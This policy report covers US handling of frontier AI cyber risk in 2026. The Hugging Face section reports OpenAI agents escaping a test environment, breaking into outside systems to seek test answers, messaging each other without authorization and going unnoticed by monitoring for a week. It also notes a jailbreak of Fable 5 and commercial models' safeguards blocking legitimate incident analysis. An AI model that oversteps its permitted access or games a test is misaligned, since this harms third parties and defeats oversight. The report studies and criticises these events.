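How soon criminals get such abilities depends partly on open models like DeepSeek's, which people can run without the developer watching. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper to run. One long run on a range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and little more than a dollar with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

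Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better than GLM-5.2 in the joint test but was well behind the best American models. It never gained full control of the target when tested on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, while the best models did so about half the time. It did complete the corporate range once, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot planned to let anyone download it by the end of July. This limits what Young's talks could achieve, because American developers can tell the NSC about their own models and block customers who misuse them, but they cannot withdraw a Chinese model that criminals already have.

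### How large was the threat?

One of the most alarming forecasts came from the AI industry. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), more than 100 companies, including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, warned in an open letter on August 27 that organizations had only months to prepare. The letter's examples included hospitals and water treatment plants. Many of the signatories sell AI or security services and would gain if customers took the advice. But AISI, which sells nothing, also estimates the lag behind the best models at a matter of months.

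Chris Meserole, who testified alongside Joyce in June, was calmer. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, a group that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three other large companies support. He said that cyber risks are "easy to sensationalize and overstate" and that Mythos was not a sudden jump. Researchers had predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a well-known programming test would reach 87 percent by early 2026. Most leading models scored around 80 percent, and Mythos scored 93 percent somewhat later. AI systems had also been finding previously unknown flaws in real software since 2024.

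AISI disagreed with Meserole about the jump, finding that Mythos and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" its trend. It later counted them among the largest advances it had seen. Meserole's main figure came from a test of general programming, where scores cannot go above 100 percent, so an unusually good model has little room to stand out. AISI measured hacking directly, which makes its evidence more relevant to hospitals and grids, although that evidence rests on only a few very long tasks.

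Meserole also thought the threat was real, so the disagreement matters less for Young's warning than it might seem. He worried most about small operators in water, energy and health care. Skilled attackers may not have bothered with them before, but that is likely to change as AI does more of the work. On this view, AI would mainly increase the number of attacks on places with weak defenses, a much likelier outcome than a national blackout. What attackers had done by September fits this view better than it fits the most dramatic reading of the industry's letter.

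The best argument for optimism is that defenders can use the same models as attackers, and use them first. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave selected security teams early or special access to their models so that the teams could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. When AISI tested its own research platform this way, several models found critical flaws that its engineers had missed. One complete attack chain cost less than £150 to find. The models also raised many false alarms, particularly when they read source code, so engineers had to sort through the reports.

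A software company can use AI to help patch a flaw in its product, but the hospital that uses the product still has to install the patch. Joyce expected AI to make software safer eventually but thought attackers might have the advantage in the short term, partly because patching is slow. The companies behind the August letter asked governments to give hospitals and water utilities defensive AI and people to help them use it. A small hospital with an old scanner and no security staff would probably benefit more from that help than from learning sooner what the newest model can do.

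## How the White House handled frontier models, March to September 2026

In March 2026, the White House wanted hardly any new federal rules for AI. By the time Young asked for talks in September, the Trump administration was already consulting AI developers and reviewing some of their models before release. It had also forced one company to withdraw two models.

### The March framework and the first response to Mythos

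On March 20, 2026, the White House published its recommendations for AI legislation, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The framework urged Congress not to create a new body to write rules for AI. Existing regulators would handle AI in their own fields, helped by industry-led standards. Congress would also override state AI laws that imposed "undue burdens". States could still enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children or consumers, decide where data centers go, and set rules for their own use of AI. They could not regulate how companies develop AI, or penalize a developer when someone else used its model to break the law. The framework proposed no federal duty to test frontier models in place of the state rules it would remove.

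According to *The White House has a plan for AI regulation* (Kim, 2026), the White House argued that a single national policy would let American industry innovate and that federal leadership would help the public trust AI. Trump had already signed an order in December 2025 to block state rules, saying that a patchwork of them would hurt growth.

One of the White House's recommendations was that Congress make sure national security agencies had the technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for the risks, "including through consultation with frontier AI model developers". Six months later, Young was in effect asking the White House to start doing what it had recommended to Congress.

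Less than three weeks after the framework came out, Anthropic announced Mythos and limited access to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives about the model's possible effects on their industry, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. On April 17 officials met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration wanted wider access to Mythos. At the time, the Pentagon was in a legal fight with Anthropic, which it had labeled a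 supply-chain risk.

For a few weeks, the administration seemed as if it might go much further. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on May 6 that officials were studying a process in which companies would release new models only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). Companies need the Food and Drug Administration's approval to sell a new drug in the United States, so Hassett was describing a licensing system.

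Officials also disagreed about whether the Commerce Department or the national security agencies should do the testing. CAISI, Commerce's testing office, announced new agreements with AI developers that spring, but days later its staff were ordered, without explanation, to take down the announcement, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

### The delayed draft

The executive order the White House drafted in May was milder than Hassett's comparison suggested. Under the draft, developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release. Trump planned to sign it on May 21 with technology executives around him, but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that since the previous evening he had spoken to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta,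 Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his AI adviser until March. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the United States' lead over China.

Sacks reportedly argued that the order was unnecessary because AI companies were already working with the government before releasing models, and that it might slow American companies while their lead over China was narrow (Frazier, 2026, *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*). However, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for voluntary vetting.

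A ninety-day wait before public release could have used up roughly half of the best closed models' lead over open ones in hacking, which AISI later estimated at four to seven months. But it would also have given defenders more time to repair their systems.

Trump signed a revised version on June 2 as Executive Order 14409. CSIS found it largely similar to a leaked copy of the draft, except that the review period had fallen from 90 days to 30. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reported that Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases".

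### What Executive Order 14409 asked of developers

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), applies to "covered frontier models" but does not define them. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack and to set a threshold. The NSA's director then decides which models cross it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other defense officials.

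Only hacking ability counts toward the threshold. At least as written, the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

Developers can ask officials whether a model they are building meets the definition. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners". The order's period can start earlier than the 30 days before public release that many press accounts describe. For example, a company that plans to give a model to selected security teams on September 1 and to the public on October 1 could give officials access on August 2, 60 days before the public release. The company and the government would also choose the early partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

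A company that declines to take part faces no penalty under the order, which expressly states that its section on model review does not authorize mandatory licensing. The NSA can still label the company's model, as Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, noted in a post that Breaking Defense quoted. The company may never see the test results. The agency would presumably have trouble testing an uncooperative company's model before release, when the label would be most useful.

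The licensing clause only keeps officials from basing a licensing system on this section of the order. It doesn't affect any powers they have under other laws, and officials used one of those powers ten days later.

*Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, raises the question of what happens if the tests are unfinished after 30 days, or if officials and the developer disagree about how to fix a problem. The order has no procedure for either case. The developer could apparently release the model anyway, knowing that officials might retaliate.

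Other parts of the order are closer to Young's concern about hospitals and the grid. The Treasury would set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. CISA would help agencies, states and operators such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

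The order provided no new money for any of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested clearinghouse funding for the next fiscal year. CISA had lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, and the White House was proposing to cut another $700 million from its budget.

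### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department. It required the company to get a license before letting any foreign nationals use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

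Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of phrasing requests that gets the model past its safeguards, and officials feared that hostile users could exploit it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the danger. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor flaws that were already known. It argued that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

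More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, including people from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the administration to withdraw the controls. They argued, according to the Bangladeshi news agency UNB, that other models, some of them open, could do similar things, and that defenders would lose useful tools while China caught up.

Commerce's legal position was also untested. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. But the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had said that using software remotely was not an export. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported capabilities gave some factual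 basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a rule covering every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

Lutnick relaxed the controls on June 26 so that selected American organizations could use Mythos 5, and the government lifted them on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company worked with officials to train a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

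Anthropic also tried to repeat the Amazon findings with other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested could write the one piece of attack code in the report. These were the company's own tests, but many of the models were publicly available, so outsiders with the report could repeat them. Anthropic therefore had the stronger case on whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. Officials may still have had reason to be cautious about a very capable model three days after its release, before anyone knew how much further the technique might go. That would justify a brief pause more easily than a worldwide ban on foreign users.

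*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable from the market voluntarily. The dispute also made such requests less voluntary, because any developer that later considered refusing the government had to bear in mind what had happened to Anthropic.

To get its models back, Anthropic promised more than the order asked for. It agreed to give officials early access to its safeguards as well as its models, and to provide staff and computing power for government testing. In late June, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Google gave officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July. By midsummer the leading developers were doing much of what the order envisaged, although the framework for it was not finished.

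### The unpublished framework of August

The White House announced on August 3 that it had completed the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that officials would not "broadcast" the framework's contents to everyone just because they were unclassified. The order classified the hacking tests but did not require secrecy for the framework, which the White House chose to keep private.

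The next day, White House staff went over the document with those three companies, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms. People briefed on the meetings described the document to reporters, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) has the fullest account. The framework covered closed models that were state of the art and a national security risk, but it did not clearly define either of those last two criteria. Officials from several offices would share the review. They encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix serious problems.

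During the review, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit their own employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that earlier proposals often neglected the use of unreleased models inside the companies that build them. These internal controls may have been the framework's most useful addition, because a model can do damage before its release, as happened in July when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

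The framework left out open models and expressly placed no restrictions on them after release. A review before release matters most for these models, since a developer cannot take them back afterward. But the government could hardly expect a Chinese company to submit its model to the NSA, and a rule that only American developers of open models followed would have favored their Chinese rivals. Some of the American developers disliked the exemption anyway. Nolan reported that they feared customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

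It was also unclear whether any foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners with early access, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

### The argument over voluntary review

The administration had a reasonable case for keeping the review voluntary. Five leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, so a legal requirement might have added paperwork but little extra access. Officials could also change a voluntary process quickly when a new model surprised them, whereas Congress had not yet passed a law on frontier models. A license requirement would make American developers wait while Chinese developers did not, and defenders would get better models later. The Congressional Research Service thought early access might help agencies detect vulnerabilities and possible misuse sooner.

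There is also a case for some secrecy, though officials did not explain it in much detail. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and foreign intelligence services would learn what worried the NSA. Those risks are a good reason to classify test questions, but a much weaker reason to hide who gets early access or what happens when the two sides disagree.

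Most critics focused on that wider secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that rules for such an important technology should be neither secret nor voluntary (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry's power, said that the public could not judge whether the tests were any good. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or 30 days proved too short.

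Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticized the framework from the opposite side, telling Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought that such unpredictability discouraged the American industry, but that companies were adopting Chinese models mainly because of their cost (Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

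Thierer wanted less regulation than most of the other critics, but his complaint fits the events of June well. A formal license comes with published criteria, a deadline and usually a way to appeal. Anthropic had none of these when it lost the right to serve its foreign customers. It had argued for a law letting the government block unsafe models through a transparent process, so it preferred binding rules to improvised ones even though government intervention had hurt it.

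### Which office did what

By the time of Young's letter, at least six offices had a part in the government's response. The table lists their main jobs under the order and Commerce's other powers.

| Office | Main work |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency | Decides which models the order covers and helps design the classified tests |
| Treasury | Helps design the tests and the framework, and leads the clearinghouse for software flaws |
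| CISA | Helps design the tests and the framework, and issues security directives to civilian agencies |
| Commerce | Controls exports, tests models through CAISI and advises on the framework |
| National Cyber Director | Advises on the tests, the threshold and the clearinghouse |
| National Security Advisor | Advises on CISA's directives and on its help for hospitals and utilities |

The Treasury had a large role mostly because of Bessent, who had worried about Mythos and the banks since April. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that he complained privately that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, according to *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026). A White House spokesperson said the two men were working closely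 together.

Congress had created Cairncross's office in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy across the government and prevent this kind of confusion. But Frazier notes that it had 85 employees and few powers of its own, so its influence depended on the director's standing with the president. Trump did not even warn Cairncross or Bessent before he postponed the May order.

Rubio, the National Security Advisor, hardly appears in these events. The order mentions his position once, as someone for CISA to consult about protecting civilian networks and getting tools to places like rural hospitals. It gives him no specified role in reviewing models, and Axios did not include him in its June list of the people running AI policy. Anthropic said it had worked with the National Cyber Director, the science office, the Treasury, Commerce and unnamed "national security agencies". NSC staff may have attended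 unreported meetings, and they probably worked on the June national security memorandum, but nothing in the public record shows the NSC leading the talks with developers.

So Young had found a real gap, though a narrower one than his letter might suggest. Developers had plenty of contact with the government, but they had no regular meeting, not tied to the release of a particular model, where officials from all the relevant departments could discuss how attackers might use AI. The National Cyber Director could have held such meetings, and Frazier wanted Congress to strengthen that office. The NSC had the advantage of already being responsible for settling disputes between departments, but it might become one more office competing for control.

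### The dialogue with China

None of these arrangements gave the US government influence over Chinese developers, whose open models worried officials and were outside the August framework. After Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

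An incident channel would be most useful when neither government wanted the incident to happen. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power company in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack, and perhaps to get help stopping it. The channel would be much less useful against hackers working for the Chinese state, such as those who used Claude in 2025, because Beijing would have little reason to admit to the hacking. It would be more useful against criminals using downloaded Chinese models, because China might be willing to act against them.

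## AI agent incidents and the push for a federal law, July to September 2026

AI safety became urgent in Congress largely because of events at AI companies. In July 2026 an OpenAI system broke into another company's computers during a test, and in September an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could wipe out humanity. When Young wrote to Rubio on September 24, a few senators were negotiating binding rules for AI developers, but their talks were about to stall.

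### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where millions of researchers and programmers share AI models and datasets. On July 16 it announced that an intruder had broken into some of its internal systems using AI agents, which carried out the entire attack in many thousands of separate actions. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services use. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models. It had reported the attack to law enforcement and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It did not know which AI model the intruder had used.

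Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own. OpenAI (2026) said that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model that it never meant to release, had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had relaxed their usual refusals. It had designed the test environment to keep them off the open internet, but they got out and targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test.

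Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26. It reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and that these made up 93 percent of the problems the agents discussed in unauthorized messages to one another. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the break-in continued. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but kept going because they wrongly expected the grading software to check how they had found it.

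OpenAI's agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by July 11, but OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert until July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Staff linked the alert to the intrusion on July 20. One OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not realize how much the agents were communicating. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, an open letter from dozens of advocacy groups, complained that OpenAI had missed the break-in for a week. That is about right, though Hugging Face's own security team had found and stopped the intruder before OpenAI noticed.

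OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" in July and a "warning shot" in August. The company said its own customers' data was unaffected. It also disclosed that the agents had used exposed login details to get into four accounts at other online services. OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs, isolated its tests more tightly and worked with the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the models' behavior. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanked OpenAI for its help but said that AI safety would not be solved "by any single company working in secret".

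Hugging Face's staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own computers. A hospital without AI specialists would struggle to run its own model during an attack.

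### The Medicare breach and a different kind of danger

In June, an OpenAI agent had already breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay was arguably more worrying than the breach, because officials who don't know about an intrusion can't check what else the intruder reached or whether the weakness can still be exploited.

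A health insurance portal is fairly similar to Young's example of a hospital. But his warning about attackers "targeting" infrastructure most naturally describes people who use AI to do harm on purpose, such as criminals who attack a hospital because they expect it to pay, or a hostile state that might attack a power grid to weaken the country. The attack at Hugging Face does not fit that description, because nobody wanted it to happen.

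This makes targets harder to predict. A power company can study which foreign governments are interested in the grid, but an agent stuck on a task may go wherever it finds useful data, passwords or computing power. If the agent has escaped from a test, the developer is also the source of the attack, and may have deliberately relaxed the safeguards that would normally prevent it. By contrast, a developer can spot and block the accounts of criminals who misuse its commercial model, as Anthropic has done.

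Runaway agents could cause a blackout by accident, even though, unlike criminals, they have no reason to cause one or demand a ransom. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents knocked out one of the company's internal services by overloading it. An old hospital system or a substation controller might fail in the same way.

The talks Young wanted would probably be more useful against spies and criminals than against runaway agents, because intelligence agencies know things about spies and criminals that AI companies don't. The most important information about a runaway agent is inside the company, and OpenAI's leaders did not have all of it. Even a well-run meeting in June would probably not have revealed what one team had seen in late May, and a duty to tell victims promptly would have helped Australia more.

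### The Anthropic resignation

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that people building AI sincerely believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Rozen reported that AI-related stocks fell worldwide on September 14, after leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development.

Coxon's warning was an insider's judgment and added no new evidence about what AI systems had done, but it came after a summer of incidents that made such judgments harder to dismiss. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) wrote that the warning had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. Her sources thought that a safety bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune might appear within a week and was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

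That bill was already under way before the resignation. Whitford (2026), in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*, reported on July 30 that Klobuchar had promised to advance a bill with Thune "immediately" after the August recess. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, attributes the bill largely to the resignation, but the resignation more likely added pressure to finish it.

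Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee planned to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He sent Altman 16 questions, due October 1, and called the company's conduct "reckless", according to LaCasse. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also pressed for a vote on their bill to create a federal program to evaluate AI systems. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, had already subpoenaed OpenAI.

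On September 9 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements and urged Congress to prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection". The company emailed congressional offices with the same request. This suggested that not all of the industry opposed regulation, though OpenAI was facing investigations and had obvious reasons to seem cooperative, and a company can support a law in general much more easily than it can accept a particular one.

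### The House kill-switch bill

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The copy of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on Lieu's website has a drafting date of July 13, three days before Hugging Face's disclosure. That timing may explain why the bill does not fit the incident well.

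The bill would apply to the few companies that sell access to an AI system costing more than $100 million in computing to develop and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a system, cut off its users, suspend risky accounts or shut it down entirely.

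Companies would have to report a "covered incident" to the department within 15 days of learning about it. The bill counts four kinds of event:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down a system
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

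The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The department would first have to determine that an incident had occurred, but most of these triggers require no deaths or damage, so it could act before an incident became a disaster. The sponsors' summary, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a broader power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

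A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also appeal to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The terms are harsh, but they include the kind of appeal that Anthropic lacked in June. The Secretary would also have to report each order to Congress, so senators would learn more than they would from private talks at the NSC.

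The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a covered incident has to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The break-in began in a test, and a model that OpenAI had never released carried out most of it. However, the bill defines red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave) as taking place "in a controlled environment", and OpenAI had clearly lost control of this one. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers did use, also took part. Even so, a company's lawyers could spend critical time disputing whether the bill applied. Congress could fix this by ending the exception once a system gets out of its test environment.

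The bill would only partly address the attacks in Young's letter. It would require developers to be able to suspend accounts that pose a risk of breaking the law, which could stop a criminal from using a commercial model against a hospital. Suspending accounts would not stop criminals who run open models themselves. Shutting down an AI system could also harm a hospital or utility that depends on it, so the bill requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules.

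At first, the White House did little in public about the incident. Its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it during the lame-duck session, before the new Congress began in January.

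### The Senate bill from Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune

The Senate bill had stronger sponsors. Thune, as majority leader, controls which bills reach the floor, and Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee. Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, could help find the Democratic votes that most bills need to meet the Senate's 60-vote threshold. But the three had not introduced the bill by late September, and most public information about it came from aides and lobbyists.

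Rozen reported that the senators were debating a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was meeting it and send government auditors to test the company's products. Rozen mentioned no fines. The duty would apply all the time, whereas the kill-switch bill's main emergency power applies after something has gone wrong. The duty's effect would depend heavily on what counted as "reasonable", which Rozen could not establish.

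The negotiators were also considering letting developers go to federal court to challenge a government decision to block the release of a model it considered unsafe. A power to block releases would have gone well beyond Executive Order 14409, which let developers choose whether to submit their models for review. The same part of the bill would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

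Anthropic had objected to part of the plan. The news service Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl News, reported that disagreements with the company had put an agreement on hold. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose their systems' risks publicly and opposed giving Commerce an ongoing power to seek injunctions. The export controls of June may explain its opposition to that power.

It is unclear how far the bill would have addressed Young's concern, because Cruz and Klobuchar described its scope differently. Gold reported that Cruz, on X, called it legislation on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". If that was the whole scope, it would not have covered an AI-enabled attack on a hospital or a non-nuclear power station, or the break-in at Hugging Face. Klobuchar spoke more broadly of "the greatest risks posed by AI models", which could include cyberattacks.

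Time was also short. On September 16, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the midterm elections as essentially gone. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said the two parties did not yet agree on the bill, so his committee could consider it only in the lame duck session. "I'm frustrated by that," he said. It is unclear whether the talks got much further. After Democrats won the House in November, they had less reason to compromise before January, and Lieu was already drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

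### Mandatory standards and the race with China

On September 16, twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to Thune, Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and the rest of the Senate, asking that the government, not AI companies, set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" safety standards. The signatories were unusually varied and included Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

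They also wanted mandatory independent audits, and evaluations of models before companies deployed them "both internally and externally". An unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, which is a strong argument for checks before internal use. But the letter has little detail on what the standards should contain, and auditors can't do much without a standard to check against.

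A duty of care might not have satisfied the signatories, because developers would first decide for themselves what precautions were reasonable. The signatories also opposed trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones, while the Senate negotiators were considering overriding some of those state laws. California had just passed a law to have independent organizations assess the risks of frontier models, and another to register AI auditors. Lieu's view was similar to the coalition's, according to Broadband Breakfast. He accepted that federal rules could displace some state rules, but would reject a bill that kept states from going further.

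Many Republicans worried more about losing the lead in AI to China. Trump said on September 14 that the government already had adequate powers over technology companies, which Rozen took to suggest that he wouldn't sign new rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signaled that the House would not act on AI before the election, Solender reported. Senator Katie Britt of Alabama said the country "must win the AI race" but also had to keep Americans safe (Yaffee, 2026, *Katie Britt*). She left open whether Congress or the industry should provide the safeguards. Thune thought Congress could guard against the most serious threats without hurting America's position.

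Fear of delay is a reasonable objection to licensing, but a much weaker one to a rule that requires a company to report an incident within 15 days or keep a working off switch, since neither requirement need delay a release. Poor control of AI agents can itself cause delays, as it did when OpenAI had to postpone training runs after the break-in.

Young's position on the two bills is unclear. Reports on the Senate talks do not name him as a negotiator, although he sits on the Commerce Committee, which would have considered the bill first. He may have supported the effort but expected it to fail. Rubio could hold the talks Young requested without 60 votes in the Senate, action by Johnson's House or a new law signed by Trump.

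## Young's request and the alternatives on offer

Members of Congress had been writing to the administration about AI and national security for nearly ten months when Young wrote to Rubio. Most of them had asked for something more specific than recurring talks, and more than half had set a deadline. Young's proposal still had advantages, because the NSC has access to secret intelligence and could have started the talks within weeks.

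### Eight other letters

Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, in December 2025. They asked when Anthropic had told the government about the Chinese hacking campaign and whether he knew of similar cases (Office of Sen. Hassan, 2025). His office did not immediately respond when Cybersecurity Dive asked for comment.

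Chuck Schumer was worried about states and cities. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that he asked the Department of Homeland Security for a plan and criticized the department for ending its funding of a center that shared threat warnings with local governments. His concern also applies to Young's examples, because cities and counties own many hospitals and utilities.

Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, defended CAISI in a letter after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it had orders to stop publishing its test results. He wanted CAISI to keep testing models and to publish its research where possible (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026). CAISI published its joint test of Kimi K3 in July, so any such order was not absolute.

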